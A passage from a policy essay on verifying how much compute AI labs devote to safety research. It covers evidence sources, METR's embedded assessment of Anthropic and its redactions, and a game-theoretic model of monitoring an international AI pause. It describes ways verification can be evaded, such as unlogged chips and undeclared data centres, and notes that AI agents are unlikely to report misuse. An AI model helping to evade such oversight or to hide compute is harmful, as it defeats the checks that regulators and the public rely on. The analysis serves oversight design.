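The most important assumption is that the log is complete. If a company leaves 50,000 chips out of it, the auditor could read every project in the log and find nothing wrong. Lifland therefore treats the search for hidden compute as a separate job from checking the compute auditors can see. The search requires different evidence, such as purchase records, electricity bills and a physical count of the chips. A company with a million chips has 24 million GPU-hours a day, and its logged jobs and idle time have to add up to that.

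### Where else could the evidence come from?

An auditor who relies only on the company's log has to trust the company to keep it accurately. Other sources can confirm parts of the log, but each misses something different.

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded auditors | What a project was for, judging by its code, messages and staff | Work that the staff conceal from them |
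| Whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including orders that nobody wrote down | How much compute the whole company misused |
| Publication | That some research took place, and what it found | How many GPU-hours it took |
| Cloud records | How many chips ran and when, and often whether they were training a model or serving one | Whether the training was for safety or capabilities |
| Hardware or network monitoring | That a job used the code and data the company declared | Why the company ran it, or what unmonitored chips were doing |

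Publication is the easiest of these options and probably the weakest on its own. *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from public disclosures by 12 model developers and found that outsiders could directly verify only 21% of them using the information released with them. Vague wording and incomplete descriptions of the method were common problems. A compute percentage published alone would be even harder to verify, because no outsider can rerun two weeks of a company's work to check the total.

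Whistleblowers have the best record so far, since people who knew OpenAI's Superalignment team revealed that it had not received the compute it was promised. If 20 people know about some misuse and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If only five people know, it is 23%. AI agents make whistleblowing less likely, since a manager with a few hundred agents may be able to do what once took a whole team, and the agents are unlikely to report misuse to a journalist.

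When a lab rents its chips, the cloud provider can help check how they were used, because the lab can't easily alter the provider's records. A large training run keeps thousands of chips exchanging data in a steady rhythm, while customer traffic rises and falls with the time of day, so a provider can often tell them apart without reading the lab's data. But this distinction has become less useful as training has changed. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting problems, which looks a lot like serving customers. A capability team's coding agents run as inference too. The largest providers have also invested in the labs they serve, so they aren't neutral.

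*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a group that builds verification tools, gives examples of claims a company might want to prove: that certain chips are only doing inference, that the model running on them has passed particular tests, and that a training run is following agreed code and data. The last would be the most useful for checking a safety share, because an auditor could read the code and be sure it was what ran.

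*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a way for a company to provide evidence of what its data centre ran without giving away secrets. Taps on the data centre's network record this evidence. The company keeps the records and gives the verifier only signed hashes, which are short codes computed from the data. If anyone changes a record later, it no longer matches its hash. The verifier can then pick a few records at random, and the company has to load the originals into a secure computer that both sides trust. That computer releases only an answer in a pre-agreed format, such as "this job was inference on an approved model".

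The system can also rerun part of the work on several different machines to check that the evidence is real. This is difficult because two runs of the same job may not match exactly, even when nobody has cheated. Chips round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The verifier has to accept small differences without letting a cheater hide anything in them.

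*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes the design as a working draft of a system that engineers could add to existing data centres. That is a big advantage if a slowdown might start next year, since replacing existing chips with ones that have built-in monitoring would take years. But even a perfect version would only establish which code ran on which data. Someone would still have to read an experiment's code and judge whether it was safety research.

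### What happened when METR went inside Anthropic?

Embedded auditors, who have nearly the same access as employees, are best placed to make that judgement. The best evidence on how this works in practice comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which requires much the same records as a compute audit.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) puts METR's team at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment from Anthropic other than free use of its models. According to METR's description, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the data it received included training compute in each domain, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa,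 2026) reports that this was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests.

Access like this clearly helps. In a public report in August, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than double. Brinsa recounts that METR read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not false, but it gave a different impression from the private one. An auditor of compute shares should expect to find many such figures, each defensible but all skewed in the same direction.

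The public saw much less than METR did because Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. It published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

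Anthropic said it redacted the information because publishing it could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is reasonable for algorithmic progress, and people who want a slowdown should be glad if a lab keeps its best training methods to itself, but it is much weaker for compute shares. A competitor couldn't train a better model by learning that safety research gets 9% of Anthropic's research compute instead of 6%. But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute information as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish, so a law would have to explicitly bar companies from redacting the shares.

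METR had planned to check how Anthropic's compute was split between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The 6% safety share that Anthropic published in September is therefore still the company's own estimate. Whatever Anthropic's reason, a company can end a voluntary audit whenever it likes.

METR's other reviews involved fewer redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on an internal document, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave access to their most capable internal models. Except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important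 to its conclusions. Companies seem fairly willing to let evaluators write about how their models might misbehave, but much less willing to let them write about how the models are built, and compute allocation is closer to the second subject.

Gyges (2026) argued in September, before METR published its assessment, that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, too many social ties to the labs, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR itself discloses that it works from a building that also hosts lab staff, and that one member of the assessment team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access later if it criticises redactions.

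Gyges goes too far in dismissing METR altogether, since METR published its criticism of the redactions, which is how readers know about the dropped check. But the objection about authority is right. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and a bank can't remove its supervisors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace in October but can still require some redactions. A statute could give evaluators the authority that this access doesn't, by letting a regulator choose the auditors, charging the companies for them, and making it illegal to cancel a check once it has begun. In the meantime, Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena METR's full assessment.

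### Checking a rival country

An auditor inside an American lab can appeal to an American court, but inspectors who suspect another country of cheating have no court to go to. That country's government may be helping its companies hide the evidence, and whistleblowers there might go to prison.

Compute is still the best thing to inspect. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure it, for example by operations per second, memory and the connections between devices, and that only a few companies have much of it. Inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres and use hashes and random challenges to check what the chips are doing.

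The obvious way to evade these checks is to use undeclared data centres. If a country had the equivalent of five million H100s and hid 2% of them, it could use those 100,000 chips to repeat one of the largest training runs of 2025 in less than five months. The chips would need roughly 140 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide from satellites but not impossible, especially next to a factory that uses more. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* leaves undeclared sites out of its design, on the grounds that the solutions are more political than technical. Countries would need to track new chips from the factory onwards and accept some uncertainty about how many chips the other side already has.

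The need for secrecy makes even declared sites hard to inspect. An inspector who can confirm that a cluster isn't training a forbidden model may also learn how a rival's military uses AI or where its security is weak. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness that would prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

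Gan's paper examines how long a pause by two rival countries could last if it continued only while both wanted it. In the paper's example, one country is six months behind the other. It would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because it initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas and has less left to copy as it gets closer.

Both countries then pause capability research, but their compute keeps doubling every six months, so the later the follower secretly resumes, the faster it catches up. It reaches the leader's frozen level in 12 months if it resumes at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumes after one year, and 5.7 months if it resumes after two. The leader has to discover the violation and respond within that time.

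In Gan's example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if both race. A country that gets caught in time ends up in the race. If the chance of that is p, cheating is worth

1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p)

on average, which equals 2.5 when p is 0.32. So a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating not worthwhile.

The shorter the response window, the harder inspectors have to work to have a 32% chance of catching a violation in time. If they would detect an ongoing violation at an average rate of m times a month, and the window is w months, the chance of catching it in time is 1 − e^(−mw), so m has to be at least 0.383 ÷ w to reach 32%. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. With Gan's numbers, this limits m to 0.056.

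| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Detection rate needed | Highest rate both would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| 18.9 | 6.9 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.056 |

The countries can therefore sustain cooperation through month 18.9. After that, any monitoring good enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to them. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last through month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the agreement never works. In this model, cheap and fast verification is worth much more than verification that is only thorough.

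The example assumes that a country can respond as soon as it learns of a violation. If restarting its own programme took two months, the window a year into the pause would be 6.6 months instead of 8.6. That is below the 6.9 months the agreement requires, so the pause would be supportable for less than a year.

Deterring a country from cheating also takes much less monitoring than stopping it. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would take a detection rate of 0.19, more than three times the rate the countries would pay for. A government that thinks its rival might cheat for reasons outside the model, such as a change of leader, would find a 68% success rate unacceptable.

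The exact dates shouldn't be taken seriously, because Gan assumed the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and held the time available to catch a cheating leader at 12 months. The game also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, but in Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still be first to reach AI that beats top experts. The direction does seem solid. As long as compute keeps growing, a violation takes less time, so inspectors have less time to find it. A limit on the total number of chips would stop that time from shrinking, which is another argument for including one in any long agreement.

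If two countries had equal compute but one was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

If the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader and inspectors can verify it, cooperation can last until month 25.5, more than six months longer than it otherwise could. The research makes a catastrophe less likely while both countries comply, so each has more to lose by cheating. But this commitment is much harder to verify. Inspectors can count a rival's chips, and perhaps confirm that none is training a new model, without learning much about its research. To confirm that the chips are being used for real safety research, they would have to read the code and question the scientists, who would be reluctant to explain a frontier model's weaknesses to a foreign government. The countries could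 instead publish the research, as the AI Futures Project proposes for companies, and use inspectors only for whatever either side wanted to withhold.
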